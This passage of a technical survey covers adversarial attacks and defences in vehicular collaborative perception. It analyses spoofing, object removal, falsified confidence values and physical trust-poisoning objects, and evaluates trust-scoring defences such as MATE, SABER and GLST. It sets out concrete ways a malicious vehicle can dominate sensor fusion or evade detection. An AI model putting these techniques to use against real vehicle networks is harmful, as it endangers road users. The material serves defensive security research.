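For vehicles, the match loss covers only boxes that the ego agent detects on its own. This avoids penalising an honest teammate for revealing a hidden car. But the match loss also doesn't increase when an attacker spoofs a car behind the truck or removes a real one, because the ego agent had no box there. Only the reconstruction loss can reflect these changes.

Other vehicles can help if they see the same place. CAD, the defence that Zhang and colleagues developed alongside their fabrication attacks, has every vehicle share a map of which areas are occupied and which are free. If one vehicle marks a patch of road as free and another marks it as occupied, CAD reports a conflict, even if the ego agent sees neither the road nor the car. It also checks the final detections against the merged map. CAD requires an additional message that serves only the defence,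 so Zhao and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

Disagreement between agents does not show which one is malicious. If two equally trusted vehicles can see behind a truck, and one reports a car while the other reports an empty road, the ego agent has no grounds for believing one over the other. A third observer breaks the tie, provided that no more than one of the three is malicious. If the compromised vehicle is the only one with a view, no other report contradicts it, and the ego agent can judge its report only by how much it already trusts the sender.

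LUCIA, which Wang and colleagues presented with their SOMBRA attack, scores how much each sender's features deviate from the others' and scales the sender's attention weight accordingly. A suspicious agent then contributes less to the fusion without being excluded. However, LUCIA and MADE evaluate each frame independently, so an agent that sends false information about the same car for ten frames appears no more suspicious than one that makes a single mistake.

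### Trust as a running count

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, accumulate evidence over time. They describe trust in an agent by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which work like counts of agreements and contradictions, and its mean is

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

An agent that starts with $a = b = 1$ has a trust of 0.5. After eight agreements and no contradictions, its trust is 0.9. The distribution narrows as the counts grow, which distinguishes a new agent from one with a long, mixed record.

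Each agent tracks objects with its own sensors and sends the tracks to an aggregator, which merges them. The aggregator also needs to know what each agent could have seen, because failing to report a car behind a wall is no contradiction. MATE estimates this field of view in every frame by tracing the agent's laser beams to the point where they stop. It then scores the agent on each merged object in view. If the agent reports the object, the score $v$ is the trust in that object, and if it does not, $v$ is one minus that trust. With a confidence $c$ in the score, the counts change by

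$$a \leftarrow a + c\,v, \qquad b \leftarrow b + c\,(1 - v)$$

Almost a full contradiction counts against an agent that misses a car whose trust is 0.9. Trust in each object also has a Beta distribution. It rises when trusted agents report the object and falls when trusted agents should see it but don't. The aggregator repeatedly updates trust in the objects, then in the agents. Older evidence counts for less, and the system can weight contradictions more heavily than agreements, so that agents lose trust faster than they gain it.

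MATE allows for any vehicle to be compromised, including the ego vehicle, and its aggregator estimates trust for all of them. ROBOSAC and MADE, by contrast, treat the ego agent's view as the truth. MATE still requires the aggregator to be honest. Hallyburton and Pajic envisage it as a computing centre run by a city, so the assumption of honesty moves from the car to the infrastructure.

In tests at simulated intersections with four agents, MATE removed 94% of the tracking error added by an attack in which one agent reported nonexistent objects at fixed places. When two of the four agents reported nonexistent moving objects, it removed 76%. In another case, an agent concealed two real objects, and the merged picture hardly changed because other agents still saw them. MATE still quickly lowered its trust in the attacker. This is an advantage over defences that react only to damage, because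 the same agent might later be the only one that can see a car.

Hallyburton and Pajic list coordinated attackers, false fields of view and a low density of agents as ways to defeat the method.

### One lie among 21 reports

Suppose the compromised car has 21 objects in view. In every frame it reports 20 of them correctly and conceals the car behind the truck. If each report counts equally, its trust after $t$ frames is

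$$\frac{1 + 20t}{2 + 21t}$$

which is 0.91 after one frame and 0.948 after ten, and approaches 20/21, or about 0.952. Watching for longer does not help. The contradictions accumulate, but the agreements accumulate 20 times as fast, and the distribution narrows around 0.95 until the system is almost certain that the agent is reliable. Letting old evidence fade changes nothing either, because recent frames contain the same mixture.

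A planner could badly underestimate the risk of a collision if it takes a trust of 0.95 as the probability that each report is correct. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that a car is coming. When the agent reports an empty lane, the planner lowers that chance to 1.3%. But this agent reports an empty lane whether or not a car is there, so its report carries no information and the chance is still 20%. A trust of 0.95, like the 90% coverage of a conformal interval, is an average over many objects, and the attacker chooses the object for which it is wrong.

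Penalizing contradictions more heavily reduces the trust. If each contradiction counts as much as $k$ agreements, the limit of the trust becomes $20/(20+k)$, which is below 0.8 when $k$ is above 5. But an honest agent that misses one distant car in every frame would then have the same low trust.

### A separate record for each object

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, which keeps MATE's overall estimate and adds a separate record for each suspicious agent-object pair.

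SABER finds these pairs with a cumulative sum. It starts at zero and changes in every frame by

$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} \;\text{ after a contradiction,} \qquad \log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \;\text{ otherwise,}$$

but never falls below zero. Here $p_0$ is the usual rate of errors among honest agents and $p_1$ is the higher rate that SABER looks for. With rates of 5% and 50%, for example, a contradiction adds 2.3 and an agreement subtracts 0.64. One mistake fades within four frames, whereas three in a row bring the sum to 6.9. Crossing a threshold does not convict the agent. It only opens a record for the pair, which takes in the recent contradictions that SABER has stored in the meantime.

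The record is another Beta distribution. SABER weighs each report using $q$, its trust that the object exists, which it computes from the other agents' reports alone. The weight is proportional to $|2q - 1|$, so it is zero when the others are evenly divided ($q = 0.5$) and full when they agree. The agent's final trust is the lowest of its overall trust and the trust in each of its open records, so correct reports about the truck and the parked cars cannot make up for the car it conceals. With the same simple counts as before, nine contradictions and no agreements give the pair a trust of 1/11, or 0.09, while the pooled trust is still 0.95.

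Liu and colleagues compared SABER with earlier defences on 688 attack cases built from the simulated dataset OPV2V, each with ten honest frames followed by ten attacked ones. The table shows the percentage of malicious agents that each defence flagged at the end of an attack on one object, followed by the percentage of honest agents it flagged.

| Attack | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
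| Late fusion, removal | – | – | 97.2 / 14.5 | 90.3 / 3.5 |
| Late fusion, spoofing | – | – | 11.4 / 10.1 | 100 / 5.6 |
| Intermediate fusion, removal (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.9 / 3.5 | 30.0 / 27.7 | 94.7 / 26.0 | 85.9 / 1.3 |
| Intermediate fusion, spoofing (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.9 / 1.9 | 27.1 / 27.4 | 34.3 / 20.7 | 87.6 / 1.4 |
| Intermediate fusion, removal (SOMBRA) | 4.8 / 3.7 | 90.9 / 3.3 | 97.1 / 26.7 | 85.9 / 1.6 |

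ROBOSAC flags malicious and honest agents about equally often, so it does no better than chance against a single altered object. The same is true of LUCIA, except against SOMBRA, the attack it was published with. SOMBRA perturbs the whole feature map and therefore stands out more. The comparison did not include MADE or CAD.

These percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, but the AUC of the trust scores does not. For spoofing one object, the AUC rose from 0.531 with MATE to 0.958 with SABER in late fusion, and from 0.629 to 0.966 in intermediate fusion. These gains, 0.427 and 0.337, are the largest. For removal in late fusion, the AUC rose by only 0.045, from 0.939 to 0.984.

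Dilution doesn't easily explain that difference, because it should affect removal as much as spoofing. MATE catches nearly all the removals, so its extra weight on contradictions must offset much of the dilution. Liu and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that a spoofed car has no history and the attacker's own reports raise MATE's trust that it exists, so the contradiction looks weak. Their experiments with parts of SABER switched off support this. With one pooled record per agent, SABER still flagged 69% of removals and 75% of spoofing attacks in late fusion. When an agent's own reports could count towards $q$, it flagged 6% of removals and no spoofing attacks. Part of that drop comes from keeping the same threshold for differently scaled scores, but after Liu and colleagues adjusted the thresholds, each reduced version still accused more honest agents than the full one. Excluding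 the sender from its own check therefore seems to matter at least as much as keeping a separate record for each object.

Making MATE stricter by weighting contradictions four times as heavily did not close the gap. It flagged 36% of late-fusion spoofing attacks but also 32% of honest agents.

### What SABER leaves open

SABER assumes that there is only one attacker and that the ego agent, which does the aggregating, is honest. It also needs several frames to detect an attack reliably. In late fusion it flagged 1% of spoofing attacks that lasted five frames, 27% of those that lasted seven and all of those that lasted ten. At ten sweeps per second, five frames take half a second, in which an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 7 m. PosePert needed only three frames to build up a tracking error of 1.4 m. An attacker who switches between objects also spreads the contradictions over several records,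 which do not share stored evidence. SABER detected removals sooner, flagging 75% of them in late fusion after five frames.

SABER can also miss shifted boxes, because it counts a report as agreeing with a tracked object if their IoU is at least 0.3. For a car 2 m wide, a box with the right size and heading can be almost 1.1 m off to the side and still pass. An attack that moves the car's reported box by half a metre per frame would therefore count as agreement at first. The experiments do not test this, since they cover only removal and spoofing. Detecting small shifts would require comparing the distance between two boxes with the uncertainty predicted for their positions. If each position has a $\sigma$ of 0.2 m and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 m, so a half-metre gap in one frame is suspicious but not conclusive.

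In intermediate fusion, SABER runs the detector on each sender's feature map separately to find out which objects the map contains. The attacks in the comparison targeted an undefended detector and left traces in these separate results. An adaptive attacker could look for a map that gives the right boxes by itself but hides a car only after fusion.

In the test cases, at least two honest agents could also see the location of every spoofed car. The junction may not have that many observers. If the compromised car reports that the truck blocks its view too, its failure to report the oncoming car is not a contradiction. Liu and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model because the agent withholds information instead of falsifying it. The omission becomes dangerous if the waiting car's planner treats it as evidence that the lane is empty.

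### Making an honest agent look malicious

All these defences flag an agent that disagrees with the others. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, shows how an outsider can exploit this with TrustFlip, an attack that uses a physical object and no false messages.

One version of the object is a pair of thin parallel boards, separated by a gap, that the attacker tows behind a vehicle. Laser pulses from a car directly behind pass through the gap and hit the road, so that car reports a free road. Pulses from cars to the side hit the boards and return a shape like a car's, so those cars report a vehicle. Each car reports what it detects, but the defence concludes that the car behind is malicious. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector and the defence to design the object, but on the road only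 has to keep the victim within a narrow angle behind it. The attack still works if the victim occasionally leaves this angle, because repeated disagreements lower trust even when they aren't consecutive.

With PointPillars on OPV2V, the car behind missed an ordinary vehicle in 9% of frames and the hollow object in 61%. It missed another version, a normal car body with a reshaped rear, in 91%. But only the hollow version works against CAD, because a solid object still shows up as occupied space on the victim's map.

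The researchers ran TrustFlip against CAD, MATE, LUCIA and MADE. In the most successful combination, the defence flagged or suppressed the honest victim in 87.76% of scenarios. The largest loss of AP was 6.0 points, or 13 points in scenarios chosen because the victim saw things no other agent did. An attack on CAD counts as a success once CAD reports a conflict at the object, a milder outcome than excluding the victim. The tests include real recordings from V2X-Real with simulated returns from the object. Full-size prototypes produced the intended returns for a real LiDAR, though only with all vehicles stationary.

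TrustFlip shows that a defence can be turned against honest agents if it acts on a disagreement about one object, which it must do to catch targeted removals. SABER is probably more exposed to this than MATE, since a single persistent disagreement can cap an agent's trust. Its low rate of false accusations reflects ordinary detection errors, which are mostly brief and far away, rather than deliberately arranged disagreements.

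Liu and colleagues propose TrustReflect as a countermeasure. Each vehicle applies the defence to its own data before sending and marks suspicious-looking regions as uncertain. The receivers leave those regions out of the trust calculation. TrustReflect requires no retraining, and it reduced TrustFlip's success rate by between 35% and 100%, depending on the setting. A malicious agent could mark its own forgery to keep it out of the trust calculation, but the receivers also leave marked regions out of the fusion, so the forgery would have no effect. The agent could still mark the lane behind the truck as uncertain and withhold the oncoming car.

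## Confidence values that agents send each other

Many collaborative systems go further than TrustReflect and use the confidence a sender reports to decide how much weight to give its data. That confidence is part of the message, so a malicious agent can falsify it. The simplest attack is to report a smaller $\sigma$, which does not require computing a perturbation.

### Maps and message fields

In intermediate fusion, agents can send confidence as a map. *Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses such maps to save bandwidth. Each agent runs a detection head on its own features and gets a confidence $C$ between 0 and 1 for every cell, which is high where the head finds an object. It then sends features only for the cells with the highest confidence, together with a request map, $1 - C$, that shows where it needs information from other agents. In later rounds, a sender chooses the cells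 where its own confidence multiplied by the receiver's request is largest. On OPV2V, *Where2comm* detected objects better than DiscoNet and another intermediate-fusion detector while sending less than a hundred-thousandth as much data.

The receiver also uses the confidence in the fusion. It recovers the sender's map $C_j$ from the request map and multiplies it by the attention weight $A_j$ that the network has computed from the features:

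$$W_j = A_j\, C_j$$

If two senders get the same attention weight in a cell, but one sends a confidence of 0.45 and the other 0.9, the second counts twice as much.

This confidence measures how strongly the detection head predicts an object, not how well the agent can see the place. Hu and colleagues note that a low value may mean that there is no object or that information is missing. An honest car with a clear view of an empty lane has a confidence near zero there. It will probably send no features for those cells, and if it did, the fusion would give them almost no weight. If an attacker spoofs a car in that lane with high confidence, the honest car's view of the empty lane will do little to counter it.

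Messages that list detected objects also have confidence fields. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) is the European standard for such messages. The table shows the fields that describe the quality of each detection in ETSI's data dictionary and in the message definitions of ROS, a software framework for robots.

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Position with confidence | Yes | Coordinates and their accuracy |
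| Velocity, acceleration and angles with confidence | No | The same for motion and heading |
| Correlation matrices | No | How the errors in these values are related |
| Object perception quality | No | Confidence in the object as a whole |
| Classification | No | Possible classes with a confidence level for each |
| Object age | No | How long the sender has observed the object |

The confidence levels of an object's classes cannot total more than 100%, but a false message can meet that condition as easily as a true one. SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), the American counterpart, also defines a message structure and data elements for describing detected objects.

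The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Technical Report on CPM Object Quality* (2021), an industry study that the ETSI standard cites, separates object confidence, which describes whether the object exists, from accuracy, which describes how close the stated position and speed are to the true ones. The report expresses accuracy as a region around the estimate. The full covariance matrix for position and speed in the plane takes ten numbers. The report also notes that precision depends only on random errors and does not relate to the true error. Ten identical but wrong position estimates are perfectly precise, so a small $\sigma$ does not show that the position is right.

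### A false report with a small σ

Suppose the car waiting to turn left gets two reports of where the oncoming car is along its lane. An honest agent puts it at 0 m with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 m, and 0 m is correct. A malicious agent puts it at 4 m, further from the junction, with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 m. The usual way to combine independent estimates is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance:

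$$\hat x = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

The weights are 4 for the honest report and 100 for the false one, so

$$\hat x = \frac{4 \cdot 0 + 100 \cdot 4}{104} = 3.85 \text{ m}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{104}} = 0.098 \text{ m}$$

The error in the result is 39 times its standard deviation, which is smaller than that of either report. A planner that keeps two standard deviations of clearance would treat the oncoming car as 3.65 m further away than it is. With only the honest agent's report, it would have treated the car as 1 m closer than it is. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that 4.65 m difference in about a third of a second.

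Adding honest agents helps very little. It takes 25 of them, each with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 m, to bring the estimate back to 2 m, and the attacker can undo that by stating a $\sigma$ of 0.02 m instead of 0.1 m. Engineers use this formula because it gives the most precise weighted average when every agent is honest.

### Changing the fusion rule

Covariance intersection is an alternative when the errors of two estimates may be correlated in an unknown way, for instance because both agents have used the same third message. It multiplies the two inverse variances by $\omega$ and $1 - \omega$ before adding them, usually with the $\omega$ between 0 and 1 that minimizes the fused variance. For a single coordinate, this gives all the weight to the report with the smaller $\sigma$. If that is the false report, the fused estimate is identical to it. Covariance intersection protects against counting the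 same evidence twice, but it assumes that no agent understates its own error.

The table shows what several rules make of the two reports. The last column divides the error by the fused $\sigma$.

| Rule | Fused position | Fused σ | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance | 3.85 m | 0.098 m | 39 |
| Covariance intersection, smallest variance | 4.00 m | 0.10 m | 40 |
| Covariance intersection, $\omega = 0.5$ | 3.85 m | 0.14 m | 28 |
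| Inverse variance, σ enlarged to fit the disagreement | 3.85 m | 0.77 m | 5.0 |
| Every σ raised to at least 0.5 m | 2.00 m | 0.35 m | 5.7 |
| The same minimum, three honest agents | 1.00 m | 0.25 m | 4.0 |

Setting a minimum for $\sigma$ caps the weight of any single report. This helps the position estimate most, because an attacker can no longer gain influence by claiming a $\sigma$ below the minimum. But the attacker can still choose which position to report, and a false report at 40 m would move the estimate to 20 m. The minimum also reduces accuracy when nobody attacks, since an agent that is accurate to 0.1 m gets no more weight than the others.

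A check on the disagreement limits the position as well. The two reports are 4 m apart, while their stated errors imply a standard deviation of only 0.51 m for the difference. Suppose the ego agent refuses to fuse reports that differ by more than $k$ of these standard deviations. If the honest agent has a spread of $\sigma_h$ and the attacker states $s$, the largest error the attacker can cause is

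$$k\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + s^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + s^2} \;=\; \frac{k\,\sigma_h^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + s^2}} \;\le\; k\,\sigma_h$$

The first factor is how far away the false report may be, and the second is its share of the total weight. An attacker who claims a smaller $s$ must stay closer to the honest report but can cause a larger error overall. With $k = 3$ and $\sigma_h = 0.5$ m, the error can reach almost 1.5 m, or 1.06 m if $s$ must be at least 0.5 m. Combining the check with a minimum $s$ therefore limits the error more than either does alone, though an error of a metre still matters at a junction.

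A failed check shows that something is wrong but not which report the ego agent should drop. The agent could keep both reports and plan for the whole range they cover at two standard deviations, which here runs from 1 m in front of the true position to 4.2 m behind it. If there are two honest observers, the median of the three reported positions stays between the two honest ones, whatever $\sigma$ the attacker states. None of these methods helps if only the malicious agent can see the car.

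The ego agent could also check a sender's $\sigma$ against the sender's errors on objects that the ego agent sees itself. This would soon reveal a sender that always exaggerates its precision, but an attacker that reports 20 cars honestly and falsifies one would pass the check, as it would with trust scores that pool all objects.

### Uncertainty that the receiver measures itself

The case for weighting by uncertainty is stronger when the ego agent computes the uncertainty itself. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues) tests this on one vehicle with a camera and a LiDAR. Its module, UMoE, estimates the uncertainty of each sensor's detections with direct modelling and ten dropout runs. A separate small network for each sensor processes that sensor's boxes and their uncertainty, and another network uses the results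 to assign new class scores before fusion.

The attacks targeted only the camera, using either PGD with a budget of 4/255 or a bright spot that imitates a blinding light. The table gives AP for cars at IoU 0.7 on KITTI, a dataset of real recordings that groups objects by difficulty. Each cell shows the AP without UMoE and then with it.

| LiDAR detector | Camera images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
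| SECOND | Unattacked | 91.61 → 90.25 | 81.86 → 81.87 | 77.68 → 79.02 |
| SECOND | PGD | 87.77 → 89.36 | 77.73 → 77.82 | 73.87 → 75.32 |
| SECOND | Blinded | 87.89 → 90.43 | 78.28 → 81.80 | 76.24 → 79.08 |
| PointPillars | Unattacked | 90.42 → 89.88 | 81.80 → 80.47 | 78.62 → 77.77 |
| PointPillars | PGD | 85.48 → 88.65 | 75.41 → 77.82 | 73.27 → 75.55 |
| PointPillars | Blinded | 84.59 → 89.99 | 78.28 → 80.31 | 75.70 → 77.81 |

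UMoE improves every result under attack. The paper highlights gains of 3.17 points for PGD and 5.40 for blinding, but each is the largest in its group, and the smallest gain is 0.09. Without an attack, UMoE lowers results by up to 1.4 points. Its ten dropout runs also slow the camera detector from about 40 frames per second to 6, which is too slow for a LiDAR that completes ten sweeps per second.

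Feeding the uncertainty values straight into the fusion, without the separate networks for each sensor, gave an AP of 85.81 for easy cars under PGD, lower than the 87.77 of the version that used no uncertainty. Lou and colleagues explain that camera and LiDAR uncertainties have different ranges and react differently to the same conditions. Vehicles of different makes would probably have the same problem with each other's $\sigma$, even if none of them sent false values.

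These results support uncertainty-weighted fusion only when a car can rely on its own software to calculate the uncertainty. The attacker could alter the camera image but not how the car calculated the detection's uncertainty. Lou and colleagues did not test an attack that also lowers the uncertainty. A malicious agent wouldn't need such an attack, because it can send a low uncertainty value itself.

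UECP, a method by Yang and colleagues, bases its uncertainty on the predicted sparsity of laser points in each cell instead of on the detector's confidence. Using this uncertainty map as the fusion weight improved results, but the tests included only honest agents. If each sender supplies its own map, a malicious agent can claim dense data in any cell. If the ego agent computes the map from the received features, the attacker has to forge features that look like dense data, which is harder but possible in a white-box attack.

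The ego agent can also use geometry to check a reported $\sigma$ without relying on the sender's network. The number of laser returns from a car falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a car that returns 400 pulses at 10 m returns about 25 at 40 m. From the sender's position, the ego agent can calculate the maximum number of returns the sender could have received, and from that the smallest $\sigma$ it should accept. Each report then has its own minimum instead of a shared one. This check requires the sender's true position, and it still doesn't limit where the sender places the object.

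### What honest confidence gives away

Honest agents' confidence values also help an attacker by showing where no honest agent can contradict it. In *Pretend Benign*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025) present an attack that divides the scene by confidence, largely preserving what the agents agree on and concentrating on places where the ego agent is unsure. They report that it gets past state-of-the-art defences on OPV2V and V2XSet.

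He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, ran the Pretend Benign attack against Where2comm on OPV2V. One malicious agent lowered AP at IoU 0.5 from 91 to 37 and raised the number of false boxes per frame from 0.87 to 2.65. PGD lowered AP to 4 but produced about 30 false boxes per frame. BIM, which by their description differs from PGD only in whether the search starts from a random point, produced 321. This tenfold gap is surprising, and neither number is a reliable baseline. Pretend Benign still clearly does less total damage, but its output looks far more like an ordinary scene.

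He and colleagues argue that weighting by confidence amplifies the attack, because false features that look informative are more likely to be sent and then get a high weight. Their formulas support the argument, but they tested no detector without confidence weighting, so the size of the effect is unknown. Tao and colleagues compared three detectors under their own spoofing attack, and the defence CAD worked about equally well with each, stopping 32.0% of attacks with ordinary attention-based fusion, 32.2% with V2VNet and 33.1% with Where2comm. These rates do not measure the damage to an undefended detector, but they do not suggest that Where2comm is especially exposed.

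In the attack by Tao and colleagues, a malicious agent uses the occupancy maps that vehicles exchange for CAD to find places unknown to all the others. If a defence does not share these maps, the attacker estimates them from the feature maps. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each defence stopped on Adv-OPV2V. The older attacks are those of Zhang and colleagues, and GCP is a defence that checks whether objects stay consistent over space and time.

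| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, older | 12.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 83.5 |
| Spoofing, Tao and colleagues | 14.8 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Removal, older | 14.2 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 90.1 |
| Removal, Tao and colleagues | 12.2 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 78.2 |

The paper's claim that the attack reduces defence success "by up to 62%" refers to the relative drop in CAD's success rate against spoofing, from 83.5% to 32.0%, or 51.5 percentage points. ROBOSAC and GCP stopped the new spoofing attack slightly more often than the older one, but they had missed most of the older attacks, so the new attack had little room to improve. Removal improves much less than spoofing because the attacker must target existing cars and cannot choose an unobserved place.

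CAD's loss looks smaller when measured by the share of malicious messages it flagged, which fell from 71.2% to 58.7%, but the share of honest messages it flagged rose from 0.8% to 9.1%. False objects are also easier to detect when they stay in place longer. When the attack continued for three more frames, CAD stopped 63.2% of the new spoofing attacks and all of the older ones.

Two further tests support the idea that the attack works by finding places the other vehicles can't see. CAD stopped 15.1% of the spoofing attacks with one honest vehicle in the group and 36.2% with three. It also stopped more attacks when the attacker misjudged what the other vehicles could see, with 52.1% stopped when 30% of the attacker's information about their views was wrong.

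Tao and colleagues suggest adding noise to the shared maps, rounding the confidence values or randomizing which views the vehicles share. They expect all of these to reduce detection accuracy and have not tested them. The test with the 30% error shows the most the defence could gain, because only the attacker's copy was wrong, whereas noise in the shared maps would also affect CAD's own comparison. Ending map sharing would not help either, because even when an attacker exploits the maps, CAD stops about twice as many spoofing attacks as the defences that don't use them.

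### Trust scores for confidence-weighted fusion

GLST, the defence that He and colleagues propose for systems like Where2comm, gives each sender a trust score made up of three parts. The first measures how far its whole feature map is from everyone else's. The second looks only at cells where the ego agent's class scores are uncertain and its features are strong, and measures how far the sender's features there are from a reference. In groups of up to three agents, the reference is the ego agent's own features, and in larger groups it is an average weighted by the first score. The third part measures how similar the sender's pattern of features across those cells is to the ego agent's. The weighted sum of the three, $t_j$, then multiplies the fusion weight:

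$$\tilde W_j = \frac{t_j W_j}{\sum_i t_i W_i}$$

The uncertainty that selects the cells comes from the ego agent, so a malicious agent cannot falsify it in a message. The table gives AP at IoU 0.5 under Pretend Benign.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

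LUCIA does best against one attacker but fails against two, because it compares the agents' features with each other and the two attackers' features are similar. With two attackers, its average trust was 0.68 for honest agents and 0.62 for malicious ones. GLST's averages were 0.32 and 0.02, so a malicious agent would count about a fourteenth as much as an honest one with the same attention and confidence. ROBOSAC improves from 49 to 75 when a second attacker joins, perhaps because a single attacker changes the output too little for its check to detect.

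The attackers in these tests worked independently and did not adapt to GLST. He and colleagues do not report GLST's accuracy with honest messages or the accuracy of the ego agent alone. An OPV2V frame has at most seven vehicles, so four attackers leave at most two honest teammates. The AP of 67 may therefore come largely from the ego agent's own data, and it is unclear whether collaboration still improves detection with four attackers.

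GLST also does not check a sender's stated confidence. $W_j$ still contains $C_j$, so an agent with reasonable trust can raise its weight in a cell by claiming more confidence there. The threat model covers altered features but not a confidence map that contradicts them. Each sender has one trust score for the whole scene, although the second and third parts concentrate on selected cells. Those cells probably do not include the lane behind the truck, since the ego agent gets no laser returns from it and its features there are likely to be weak.
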